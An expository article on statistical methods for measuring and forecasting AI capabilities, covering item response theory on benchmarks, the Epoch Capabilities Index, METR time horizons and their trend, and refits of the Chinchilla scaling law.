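A right-or-wrong score carries less information than the probability that a language model gives to the right option. But many companies do not reveal these probabilities, and systems that reason at length before answering have no simple probability to report. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* therefore fits a single two-parameter model to both kinds of data, assuming that a system's probability for the right option equals its average success rate. In simulations, adding systems with probabilities improved the estimates of the question parameters more than adding systems with right-or-wrong scores did. Adding noisy right-or-wrong scores to an already precise set of probabilities could increase the error, because the method weights both equally. In combined records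 from two public leaderboards, estimated abilities differed systematically between the two testing procedures, so an ability estimate depends on how the language model was tested as well as on the model itself.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Because single benchmarks soon become too easy, the research group Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method, uses the two-parameter formula with whole benchmarks in place of questions:

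expected score = σ(slope × (capability − benchmark difficulty))

Each benchmark has its own slope, which serves as its discrimination parameter. The score is a fraction between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the group first rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0. With four options, for example, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%. If a known share of a benchmark's questions is faulty, the group also rescales scores so that the best achievable score counts as 1.

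According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index covers 41 benchmarks, linked by language models that have been tested on several of them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the older one, system P scores 50% and system Q scores 88%, so Q's ability is two units above P's. On the newer one, Q scores 27% and system R scores 73%, so R is two units above Q. R is then four units above P, although the two have never been tested on the same benchmark, and the formula predicts that R would score 98% on the older one. This comparison depends entirely on Q, so if the older benchmark had been in Q's training data, Q's score there would be too high and the estimated distance from P to R would be too large.

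The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 (at a medium setting). *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and objects that the modeling assumptions determine the size of its steps. Rasch's formula supports this objection, because σ(θ − b) can also be written as A / (A + D), where A = e^θ and D = e^b, without changing any predictions. If a system's θ goes from 0 to 1 to 2 in successive years, it improves steadily as measured by θ, but its A goes from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4, which looks like acceleration.

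This matters because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the scale to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. An upward bend in the index would mean that the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks had begun to multiply faster. Because the data contain no absolute unit of intelligence, the bend would not show that intelligence itself was growing faster.

### The same questions in other languages

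Adaptive tests and short tests both reuse question parameters from earlier fits, which is safe only if those parameters stay the same. Translating the questions is a simple way to check this, since translation should not change their content. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 language models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a broader set of 400 knowledge questions in seven. They fitted all three formulas separately in each language.

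Under Rasch's model, the rank correlation of difficulties between languages averaged 0.50 for the mathematics problems and 0.52 for the knowledge questions, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty in every language. It ranged from 0.19 between French and Telugu to 0.72 between German and Russian. Guessing parameters correlated at about 0.35 between languages, and discriminations at only about 0.10. Sampling noise is not the main cause of the low correlation for discriminations, because fits to separate halves of the language models agreed well within a single language.

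After adjusting for the overall difficulty of each language, Dhar and colleagues found that 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the knowledge questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift would change a 50% chance of success by about 22 percentage points.

Rankings of language models transferred between languages much better. The researchers selected the most informative half of the questions in one language and used those questions to rank language models in another. Under Rasch's model, the rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the full mathematics set and 0.88 with those from the full knowledge set. Shifts in individual questions presumably cancel when a score averages over many of them. The three-parameter formula did as well on mathematics, but its correlation on the knowledge questions was only 0.73. Choosing questions only by how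 many language models answered them correctly worked as well as Rasch's model on both sets.

The study covers only language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent across languages. Even so, its results are a reason for caution about the example of X and Y, whose difference in ability came entirely from discriminations, the item parameters that transfer least well. Poor transfer probably affects a short adaptive test more than a full benchmark, because the short test relies on the item parameters of a few questions.

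### Language models stronger than the ones fitted

Developers most want short tests when a new model is better than the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested whether short tests work in that case. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 language models. Each method had access to the complete answers of a reference group of models and estimated a new model's score on the whole benchmark from its answers to only 50 questions.

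The simplest method reports the average on 50 random questions. When the new systems came from the same mix as the reference group, its average error was 4.8 percentage points. Nearly every other method did better, but choosing the questions carefully helped little. A regression that predicts the full score from the answers to 50 random questions had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for gp-IRT. Trying 10,000 random sets and keeping the best reduced the regression's error only to 2.7.

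Zhang and colleagues then took the weaker half of the language models as the reference group and the strongest 30% as the new systems. The average score on random questions was as accurate as before, with an error of 4.6 points, because it doesn't use the reference group. The regression's error rose to 13.6 points. More answers from the new system barely helped the regression. With 200 questions, its error was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the average.

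The regression fails because it is fitted to the relationship between answers to the chosen questions and total scores among weaker systems, and by design it pulls its predictions toward those systems' scores. A much stronger system answers nearly all of the chosen questions correctly, a pattern that was rare or absent in the reference group, so the regression underestimates its score. Methods based on item response theory had smaller errors (4.7 points for gp-IRT), probably because a logistic curve still gives sensible predictions when ability rises above the old range. Economic formulas had a similar advantage over flexible algorithms when the lotteries changed in Andrews and colleagues' tests. But gp-IRT still did no better than the plain average.

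One method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It is called augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, and statisticians had long used it for other purposes. It starts from the average on n random questions out of N and corrects for the luck of the draw:

estimate = sample average + (N − n)/N × (average prediction on unasked questions − average prediction on asked questions)

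A regression uses the reference group's answers to predict how the new system will do on each question. Suppose the new system answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. The regression predicts 70% on those 50 and 66% on the other 950, which suggests the sample was a little too easy. The estimate for all 1,000 is then 80 − 0.95 × (70 − 66), or 76.2%.

AIPW still works on stronger systems because it uses only the difference between the two predictions. If the regression underestimates the new system by 20 points on every question, the error cancels. If its predictions are useless, the difference will be close to zero on average, and the estimate will be close to the sample average. But the gain is modest, because AIPW can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction about equal to the squared correlation between predictions and actual answers. A correlation of 0.5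 would reduce the variance by at most about a quarter and the typical error by about 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured a reduction of 12.6% for stronger systems, against 30.4% for similar ones.

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven of the benchmarks, with 30 reference systems and a tenth of the questions. They used data that Zhang and colleagues had prepared, so the replication checks the analysis more than the data. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

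| Method | Zhang, similar systems | Zhang, stronger systems | Bowyer, similar systems | Bowyer, stronger systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Bowyer and colleagues propose a new method that combines informative questions with a more flexible regression. It was the most accurate method on similar systems, with an error of 1.5 points, but its error on stronger systems was 10.5 points. AIPW was the most accurate on those, although its lead over the plain average was within the margin of error. Even when the reference group included every system below the strongest 30%, all the regression methods had errors of more than seven points.

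In the replication, the researchers also held out a whole family of language models, such as all the Qwen systems, while keeping the range of ability the same. The error of their best method stayed at 1.5 points. An unfamiliar developer therefore causes much less error than an unfamiliar level of ability.

### Whether a few fresh scores repair the error

A developer might be able to correct the forecast for a new system by running a few benchmarks on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this with BenchPress, a program that fills the gaps in a table of benchmark scores. It converts the scores to logits and puts each benchmark on a common scale. It then estimates each missing value by adding an overall level, an offset for the language model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction based on two factors. Without the correction, this is close to the two-parameter formula with benchmarks in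 place of questions.

The test used 27 language models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, the program learned only from models released earlier, then received one, five or ten of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

Part of that improvement is an artifact, because the median includes the scores that the program had already seen, counted as errors of zero. If a system has 30 published scores and the program sees ten of them, the median falls at about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 scores it had to predict. With five scores revealed, it falls at about the 40th percentile. The typical error on benchmarks that the system has not taken must therefore be larger than 2.6 points, and the gain from five scores to ten is smaller than it looks. An error of around five points is still useful for deciding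 which benchmarks to run, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than that.

The reply is partly right, but fresh data are not enough. Every method in Zhang and colleagues' test had 50 fresh answers from the new system, and most still failed on stronger systems. Success depended on how the methods used those answers. The regressions fed them into a relationship learned from weaker systems, whereas AIPW and the plain average estimated the score directly from the new answers, with AIPW using the older systems only for a small correction. BenchPress resembles the regressions because it predicts scores on benchmarks where it has no answers from the new system, so its predictions depend on the old relationships between benchmarks still holding. A developer who needs a trustworthy score on a particular benchmark can usually get within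 about two points by testing the system on 200 random questions from it, without a model of ability.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions none of the fitted language models could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test will quickly give a stronger system those questions, but it can't distinguish the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. They recommend refitting regularly as new results arrive, but that works only after some systems have begun to solve the questions. Until then, difficulty has to be estimated from something other than language models' answers, such as how long the work takes a skilled person.

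## Task length as difficulty: time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it, so the difficulty doesn't depend on any language model having attempted the task. A model's ability can then be expressed as a time horizon, the length of task it completes with 50% probability, which is a unit non-specialists understand. The horizon is not the time an agent spends working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

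### From human times to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four file names is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run about 30 times as fast takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody produced a usable time, an expert estimated the length. METR has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the lengths are expert estimates.

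Each AI agent, a language model equipped with software tools, attempts each task several times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to each language model's results:

logit of success = slope × (log₂ of horizon − log₂ of human time)

Similar tasks form families, and each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

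Suppose the horizon is 60 minutes and the slope is 0.6 logits per doubling of task length. The predicted success rate is 35% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or a logit of 1.39. To reach that, the task length has to be halved from an hour 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 times, to about 12 minutes.

The 80% horizon therefore depends only on the 50% horizon and the slope. With a slope of 0.6, it is always a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) acknowledges that a two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. For example, a new version of a model might succeed more often on long tasks and exactly as often as before on short ones. The fitted curve would be flatter, perhaps with a 50% horizon of 75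 minutes and a slope of 0.45. Its 80% horizon would be only nine minutes, although the new version is at least as good on every task.

A model with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if all runs were independent, METR's curves would imply unanimous results for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share was 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than trying a new one.

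This spread among tasks of the same length makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. A Bayesian re-analysis of METR's data in early 2026 gave each task its own difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the re-analysis put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty given their length, but at 0.8 minutes for tasks drawn at random, because unusually hard tasks pull down the average success rate. METR's own figure was 15 minutes. Part of the gap between the re-analysis's two estimates is probably due to noise in the human times, which it treated as exact.

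### How much the modeling choices matter

By March 2026, the best systems were succeeding on most of METR's tasks, so there was little data at the far end of their curves. Suppose a language model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and there are few longer tasks to test it on. Its estimated horizon is five hours if the slope is 0.6, but 11 hours if the slope is 0.4. METR measured how much such choices change its estimates, often using Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

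| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a mistaken penalty on steep slopes | Recent models down by up to 20% | Generally up |
| Use another reasonable curve | Recent models down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Mostly within 5–10%, but Opus 4.6 down 40% | Down for most recent models |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | Recent models down 10–15% | Smaller effect |
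| Correct for noise in task lengths | Perhaps down 30% for the best models | Perhaps up 20% |

The penalty in the first row is a regularization term, which discourages extreme parameter values. METR had included it by mistake, which made all the curves too flat, and removed it in March.

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. If the formula predicts success with 99.9% probability and the agent fails, the penalty is 6.9 (the negative logarithm of 0.001), three times the penalty at a predicted 90%. Fitting a shallower slope reduces such penalties. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon, the main measure, fell from 12 hours to nine despite the better performance, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

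METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting the data by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every language model was the most accurate, so the differences between individual slopes seem to be mostly noise. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every language model, so it adds no information about which model is better.

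Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks where the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization, so METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. The sample of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, and most of the alternatives in the table fall within them.

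### The trend line and its rivals

In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the leading language models and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months from 13 language models released between 2019 and 2025, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. When METR (2026) introduced the enlarged task set in January, it combined new estimates for recent systems with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the doubling time was again 196 days.

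The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the slope of the trend line, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty in the human times to the analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to faster workers. The long tasks would then look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the line shows.

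The choice of a straight line is a more basic problem. The early-2026 re-analysis fitted four growth curves to the results of systems released up to December 2025. In one, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line, as METR assumes. Growth speeds up in two others, a quadratic and a power law, and levels off in the fourth. All four predicted the recorded results with the same average squared error to three decimal places (0.067). But systems almost never reach a one-month horizon under the curve that levels off, while the other three curves eventually pass any threshold, at very different dates.

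For example, suppose every doubling takes seven months in one scenario, while in another the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first three doublings take 21 months in the first scenario and 19 in the second, a difference that noise in the horizons would easily hide. Ten doublings take 70 months in the first and 46 in the second. The horizon in the second scenario becomes infinite at month 70, so that curve is not realistic over long periods, but the early data cannot rule it out.

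METR defends the exponential by noting that it fits the 2019–2025 data much better than linear growth or a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against those two curves, but it does not settle the choice among the four in the re-analysis. Adding the pre-2024 systems helps only a little, because the trend then has a bend that no single smooth curve fits well.

### A constant risk of failure

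The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length without giving a reason. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple mechanism. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that a task requires. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

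probability of success = 2^(−task length / h)

With a one-hour half-life, an agent succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. The logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 35% and 14%, so the two formulas differ most on long tasks. The half-life model also has no slope to fit, so its 80% horizon is always 32% of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is always about 1/70 of it. Under this model, the 50% horizon of a series of systems would have to double about six more times before a system succeeded 99% of the time on tasks that the latest one completes half the time. At seven months per doubling, that would take about three and a half years.

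The results do not fit a constant hazard well. A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found about a fifth. In its March analysis, METR also fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall during a task. Its held-out accuracy was similar to the logistic curve's. After correction for noisy task lengths, the Weibull curve gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes, compared with the 2 hours 12 minutes or so that a constant hazard would give. The hazard must therefore fall with task length, and models do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts from their performance on short ones.

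A falling hazard might mean that agents catch and repair their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in horizons to a better ability to adapt to mistakes. But a mixture of tasks could produce the same pattern even if each task had its own constant hazard, because high-hazard tasks would produce many failures at short lengths and low-hazard tasks would produce most of the successes at long lengths. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that the hazard differs widely between tasks. These results rule out a single hazard for all tasks, but they don't show whether the hazard is constant within each task.

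### The 2025 forecast against later measurements

By May 2026, METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report of November 20. They found that public language models have horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

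In March 2025 the longest time horizon was around 50 minutes. At the old growth rate, it would have reached about six hours twenty months later. The measured horizon is 4.5 times that long, a larger gap than the factor of two that a different sample of tasks typically causes. Some of the gap may still come from the change of tasks, since a model's horizon can differ between task sets.

Horizons kept multiplying, as Kwa and colleagues had forecast by extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the doubling time got shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 3.6-month doubling time is about 110 days. Growth that steadily speeds up would produce this sequence, but so would a switch from one constant rate to a faster one around 2024. These two explanations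 would give quite different forecasts for 2028.

Kwa and colleagues also expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon of 27 hours is 2.6 doublings short of that. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in about September 2027. Even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in about June 2028, before the original range begins.

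Allowing for a change in the growth rate produced a better forecast. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, because recent growth might be faster (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). By March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought these numbers were much too low. But the horizon measured in November was 27 hours, close to the January median. The Opus 4.6 result was a single estimate with a very wide interval, and so had been a poor reason to abandon the forecast.

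None of this tests the forecast outside tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to much shorter horizons when models are used inside OpenAI and Google. The horizon also depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

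### Whether every doubling is the same step

A straight line on METR's chart shows steady progress only if each doubling of task length is an equal step in ability. The objection that modeling assumptions determine the size of the steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index applies here too. The minutes a person needs for a task are a real unit, but going from three-minute to six-minute tasks might require much less improvement than going from three-hour to six-hour tasks.

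Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 language models. They kept the logistic formula but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible rising curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. They fitted the curve's shape to the data and used the same curve for all language models. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A language model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families of tasks, the flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

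Their own results also show that METR's chart tracks Rasch ability well and that the recent part of its trend does not depend much on the flat stretch. They estimated each language model's ability on the Rasch scale, without converting it to minutes, and compared it with the logarithm of METR's published horizon. After adjusting the zero point and unit, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). The flat stretch mostly affects systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the straight and flexible versions nearly coincide.

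The reply shows that two scales agree, but not that either has equal steps, because the step size on the Rasch scale is also a convention. This does not matter for forecasting when AI will complete week-long software projects half the time, which only requires measuring tasks in human time. But judging whether AI progress is speeding up requires a scale with meaningful steps, which the horizon data alone cannot provide.

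BRIDGE (2026) connects the two approaches by relating item response difficulties to the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian describe the general procedure, which first estimates difficulties and abilities from AI results alone and then fits a curve from difficulty to human time. Suppose 15-minute tasks have an average difficulty of 0 and each doubling of length adds one unit. A language model with an ability of 2 then has a horizon of one hour. The same curve can assign a length to a task that nobody has timed. If the AI results give the task a difficulty of 3, its implied length is two hours.

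This could save expensive human work, but the implied length may be far from the time a person would take. In the early-2026 re-analysis, ordinary variation in difficulty was equivalent to a factor of 4.7 in length, so a task with an implied length of two hours could easily take a person 25 minutes or nine hours. Averages over many tasks would be more reliable if human time still predicts difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite research in which human time was a poor predictor of difficulty for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant work.

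The conversion curve is also unknown beyond the longest tasks with usable results, which take about 30 hours in Nguyen and Fithian's data. If the curve is flat between a week and a month, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from a week to a month, but if it is steep, the horizon could stall while ability kept rising at the same rate.

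## Scaling laws for loss and for task performance

METR's trend line is based on release dates, so it can be tested only by waiting for new models. Scaling laws use quantities that a developer chooses, mainly the size of a language model and the amount of text used to train it. The developer can train dozens of small models, fit a curve to their results, and check the forecast by training a large one.

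### The formula and one prediction

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with up to 16 billion internal parameters. They described the results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of internal parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor on the loss, which remains because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

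Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimate E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, N^α is about 1,350 and D^β about 5,860. The prediction is then

L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.53), or about 8%.

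Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing power, doubling the number of parameters N means halving the number of training tokens D. Loss is lowest when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β, because at that point a small shift between parameters and data lowers one term of the loss by as much as it raises the other. In the example, the two sides are 0.124 and 0.130, so 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best ratio.

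### Re-estimating the 2022 fit

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla. The third, which fitted the formula, implied about 70. They also reported that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.454, with a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the colors and positions of the dots in a published figure. Their refit gave an exponent of 0.513 and a ratio of about 20, which agrees with the other two methods. The standard error of the exponent was 0.018, and they calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original authors then traced the discrepancy to the fitting program,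 which had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped early. When the confidence interval was calculated, the estimates barely moved from their starting values, so they looked very precise.

*Chinchilla Scaling* also gives the unrounded numbers of the original fit, so the two versions can be compared at several scales.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
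|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The two fits agree for the small model, but their predictions differ more as the penalties shrink and the floor, E, makes up more of the predicted loss. Even the small difference at 70 billion parameters matters because, according to the refit, lowering the loss from 1.97 to 1.92 would take ten times the compute.

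*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), by a second group, repeats the exercise with more exact image processing. It recovers 115 runs from the original paper and finds an interval about 0.045 wide for the exponent, more than 40 times the published width. The central estimate is again about 0.50, so the practical advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate still holds, but the original fit overstated the precision of the exponent.

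The advice is also robust to errors in the inputs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes listed in the 2022 paper differ by up to 15% from those implied by the listed designs. Refitting with either set of sizes gives a ratio of about 20. If every size is wrong by the same percentage, A changes to compensate and α stays the same. Adding a constant number of parameters to every model distorts the fit more, because it changes the small models proportionally more. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied such a constant between about −40 million and +40 million, α went from 0.20 to 0.48.

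In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much data. They used small models and left the embeddings (the parameters that convert tokens into numbers) out of their parameter counts. These two choices probably explain much of the disagreement between their result and Chinchilla's. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) generated artificial results from the Chinchilla formula, counted parameters in Kaplan's way, kept to Kaplan's range of model sizes, and recovered an exponent close to 0.73.

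### How well the runs determine the curve

Even with a correct fitting procedure, several curves may fit the data about equally well. The usual procedure starts from a few thousand guesses at the parameter values, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied it to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

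Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, since the usual procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial example, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. The disagreement is much smaller in terms of loss, because near the loss floor a large increase in compute reduces loss only slightly. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough to predict a planned model's loss but not to budget the compute needed to reach a target loss.

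The choice of runs matters as much as their number. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines runs that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. If the ratio is always 20 and both exponents are 0.35, the two penalties add up to (A + B/2.85)/N^0.35, so A = 500 with B = 1,000 fits exactly as well as A = 700 with B = 429. For a billion-parameter model with 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair predicts a loss 0.46 above the floor and the second 0.54. This extrapolation is realistic because developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run.

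The formula may also be wrong. A rival version raises the sum of the two penalties to another power, which lets size and data interact. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula had an R² of 0.992 and the rival 0.998, so both fit well. But far outside the fitted range, the Chinchilla formula's error was about seven times the rival's. In another comparison, their errors were nearly equal at that distance.

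### From compute to loss to task score

Developers usually care more about a model's score on downstream tasks than about its loss. They commonly forecast that score in two steps, predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which compares ways of cleaning web text for training, is a typical example. It fits both steps to models of up to about a billion parameters, using a power law with a floor for the loss and a logistic curve for the accuracy.

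Suppose the second curve for a four-option test is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 · σ(10 · (2 − L))

The two versions of the Chinchilla law predicted losses of 1.97 and 1.92 for the 70-billion-parameter model. These losses correspond to accuracies of 68% and 77%, so a difference of less than 3% in loss becomes a difference of nine percentage points in accuracy. Converting loss to accuracy also adds its own error. At a loss of 2.53, the billion-parameter model would score 25.4%, which is too close to guessing to tell apart on a test of ordinary length. If all the small models are on this flat part of the curve, the developer cannot tell where accuracy starts to rise or how steeply.

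*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a refinement that replaces the loss on general text with the loss on the task's correct answers. Another option is to skip the loss and fit accuracy directly to compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared the direct and two-step methods by fitting them to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicting larger ones. The direct methods were consistently more accurate. In one case, a two-step logistic fit matched the smaller runs better than a direct formula did but predicted the larger runs worse.

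### Why smooth progress can look sudden

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow, which researchers call emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of metric is often responsible. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the expected score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. On a test of 200 questions, a model with p = 0.5 would probably score zero.

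Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold, because the model gets credit only if the right option is its most probable one. Its probability for the right option could triple from 10% to 30% without changing its score, as long as some wrong option stays at 35%. With the same 30% on the right option, the model would get full credit if the other 70% were split 25, 25 and 20 among the wrong options. The loss on the correct answer is identical in both cases, which is one reason loss predicts multiple-choice scores poorly.

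A smoother metric makes progress easier to forecast, but it may not measure what the user needs. Someone who wants a working program gains little from one with 95% of its tokens correct. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) also notes, in its review of earlier work, that some jumps in performance persist after a change of metric.

### Observational scaling laws

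Training a series of models is expensive, and a series from one developer may be too weak to show any progress on a hard task. Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024 to use existing public models instead. Their observational scaling laws begin with a table of scores on standard benchmarks and reduce it to a few capability scores per model, by finding the combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the differences between models. Two formulas then link compute to the task of interest:

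capability = family's starting level + family's efficiency × log(compute)

logit of task score = weights × capabilities + constant

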